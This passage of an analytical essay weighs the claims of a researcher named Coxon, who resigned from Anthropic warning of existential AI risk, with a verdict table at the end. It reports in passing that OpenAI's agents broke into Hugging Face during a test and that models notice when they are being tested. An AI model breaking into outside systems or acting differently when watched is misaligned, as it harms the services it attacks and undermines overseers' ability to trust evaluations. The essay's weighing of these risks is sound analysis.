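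The evidence about the companies' conduct is mixed. MPR News reported that after the summer's incidents OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some work to investigate and add safeguards, and that Anthropic said it would put safety ahead of speed when the two conflict. But on 28 August, only weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, according to Nolan. Whether that was reckless depends partly on what OpenAI had fixed by then, and Coxon, who had already left, was no better placed to know than other outsiders.

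His remark about Anthropic is also slight evidence in the company's favour. Coxon had just attacked his employer, so he had good reason to mention a compromise if he knew of one, whereas staff who say such things to defend an employer may be hiding something. The evidence is only slight because a pretraining researcher would probably have missed a compromise. The remark covers only Anthropic, and neither it nor his silence about OpenAI is evidence about OpenAI.

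### Fears from before the break-in

Coxon both posted his thread and signed *Pacing the Frontier* after the Hugging Face break-in, and he told Axios that the summer's incidents had made the danger evident.

Goertzel wrote the essay to discredit the popular story, but it could help Coxon here. If Coxon already feared AI in 2021 or 2022, his fear did not come from looking back on the summer of 2026, though his resignation is then weaker evidence about Anthropic. The early fear would not show that he foresaw the attack, because a general fear of AI in 2022 is not a prediction that agents would escape from a test.

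Hindsight is more likely to have affected his description of OpenAI's staff. He published it after he had left for a competitor and after OpenAI's agents had embarrassed the company. Colleagues who once struck him as busy or cheerful might now seem oblivious. Messages he sent while working there that complained people weren't taking the danger seriously would show that he already thought so.

Hindsight can also lead people who resign on principle to doubt their choice. They often wonder whether they should have stayed, particularly if their former colleagues keep their influence and the company's shares become valuable. Any doubts Coxon has would bear on whether quitting was an effective way to reduce the danger. They would be poor evidence that he was insincere in September, because he would have formed them after learning how the public reacted and what the shares were worth. His posts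 are the best record of what he believed when he wrote them.

### How others used the account

Some people credited Coxon with more than he had said. Axios ended its interview by placing him among those who had seen AI's peak capabilities up close and were warning that "what they saw could end humanity". Coxon saw models improving and noticing when they were being tested, while the end of humanity is his forecast rather than something he observed.

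*Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident database with a summary written by AI, went further and listed the resignation itself as an incident or hazard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, attaches a notice that the database doesn't represent its official views. Anyone who counts the entries to see whether AI is becoming more dangerous would count both the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's alarm about it.

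Politicians also used the thread. Senator Ted Cruz called it "scary as hell". Huamani (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders took up Coxon's account and promised a bill to pause AI, but paddo says Sanders was already drafting one. If so, the thread gave him a better occasion to propose the bill, though perhaps no new reason. A lawmaker who wanted a more modest measure, such as routine inspection of test records, could justify it without believing Coxon.

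The critics were often just as careless about which claim they were answering. Lambert describes people who attacked Coxon over his account's metadata and his personal life, neither of which bears on whether AI is dangerous. Goertzel was more careful and may be right about Coxon's biography. But an essay about where Coxon's beliefs came from can't refute them, and it doesn't weaken Hubinger's admission about the missing plan.

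Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon never answered the most essential question, which is what people are supposed to do. He did have suggestions for companies and governments. Besides the temporary ban, he told TIME that he wanted the leading developers, at a minimum, to agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement. Ordinary readers of X can't do either of those things, so the complaint is fair as a comment on how the thread left people feeling. But it is no reason to doubt the warning, because someone can be right about a danger without knowing how to prevent it.

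Gizmodo expressed astonishment at the reaction to news it called "not-at-all breaking", and noted that Coxon had acknowledged he was revealing no secrets about what industry leaders believe. That admission makes him more credible, but it also makes his account less of a disclosure. It is hard to reconcile with his claim about executives who admit their fear only in private. Altman and Amodei had signed a public statement on the risk of extinction three years earlier. They may still sound calmer in interviews than in the office, but without a name, a date or a message, nobody can compare what they say in each setting.

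### A verdict on each claim

In this table, "supported only as opinion" means that informed people hold the view and can explain why, but the available facts don't settle whether it is true.

| Claim | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Some senior Anthropic staff believe AI could kill everyone | Well supported | Very little, since they have said so under their own names |
| The people building AI generally believe this could happen by the end of the decade | Not shown | An anonymous survey that asks for a probability and a date |
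| Executives admit to more fear in private than in the press | Not shown | Dated messages from named executives |
| OpenAI's staff have not taken the stakes to heart | Supported only as opinion | A survey of OpenAI's staff, or Coxon's messages from his time there |
| Anthropic races because it expects rivals to be less responsible | Well supported as the reasoning its staff give | Internal records in which revenue mattered more |
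| Models know when someone is testing them | Well supported for some tests | Transcripts that show how often |
| AI will soon be able to hack anything and transform any field overnight | Supported only as opinion, with strong evidence of rapid progress | Results on specific tasks by a stated date |
| The race will make Anthropic cut corners | Supported only as opinion | A record of a safety step that it skipped to save time |
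| Neither company is acting responsibly | Supported only as opinion | Proof of a broken commitment, or agreement on whether building such AI can be responsible |
| Anthropic has already compromised safety to stay ahead | Not shown, and Coxon said he had not seen it | Test logs and launch records |
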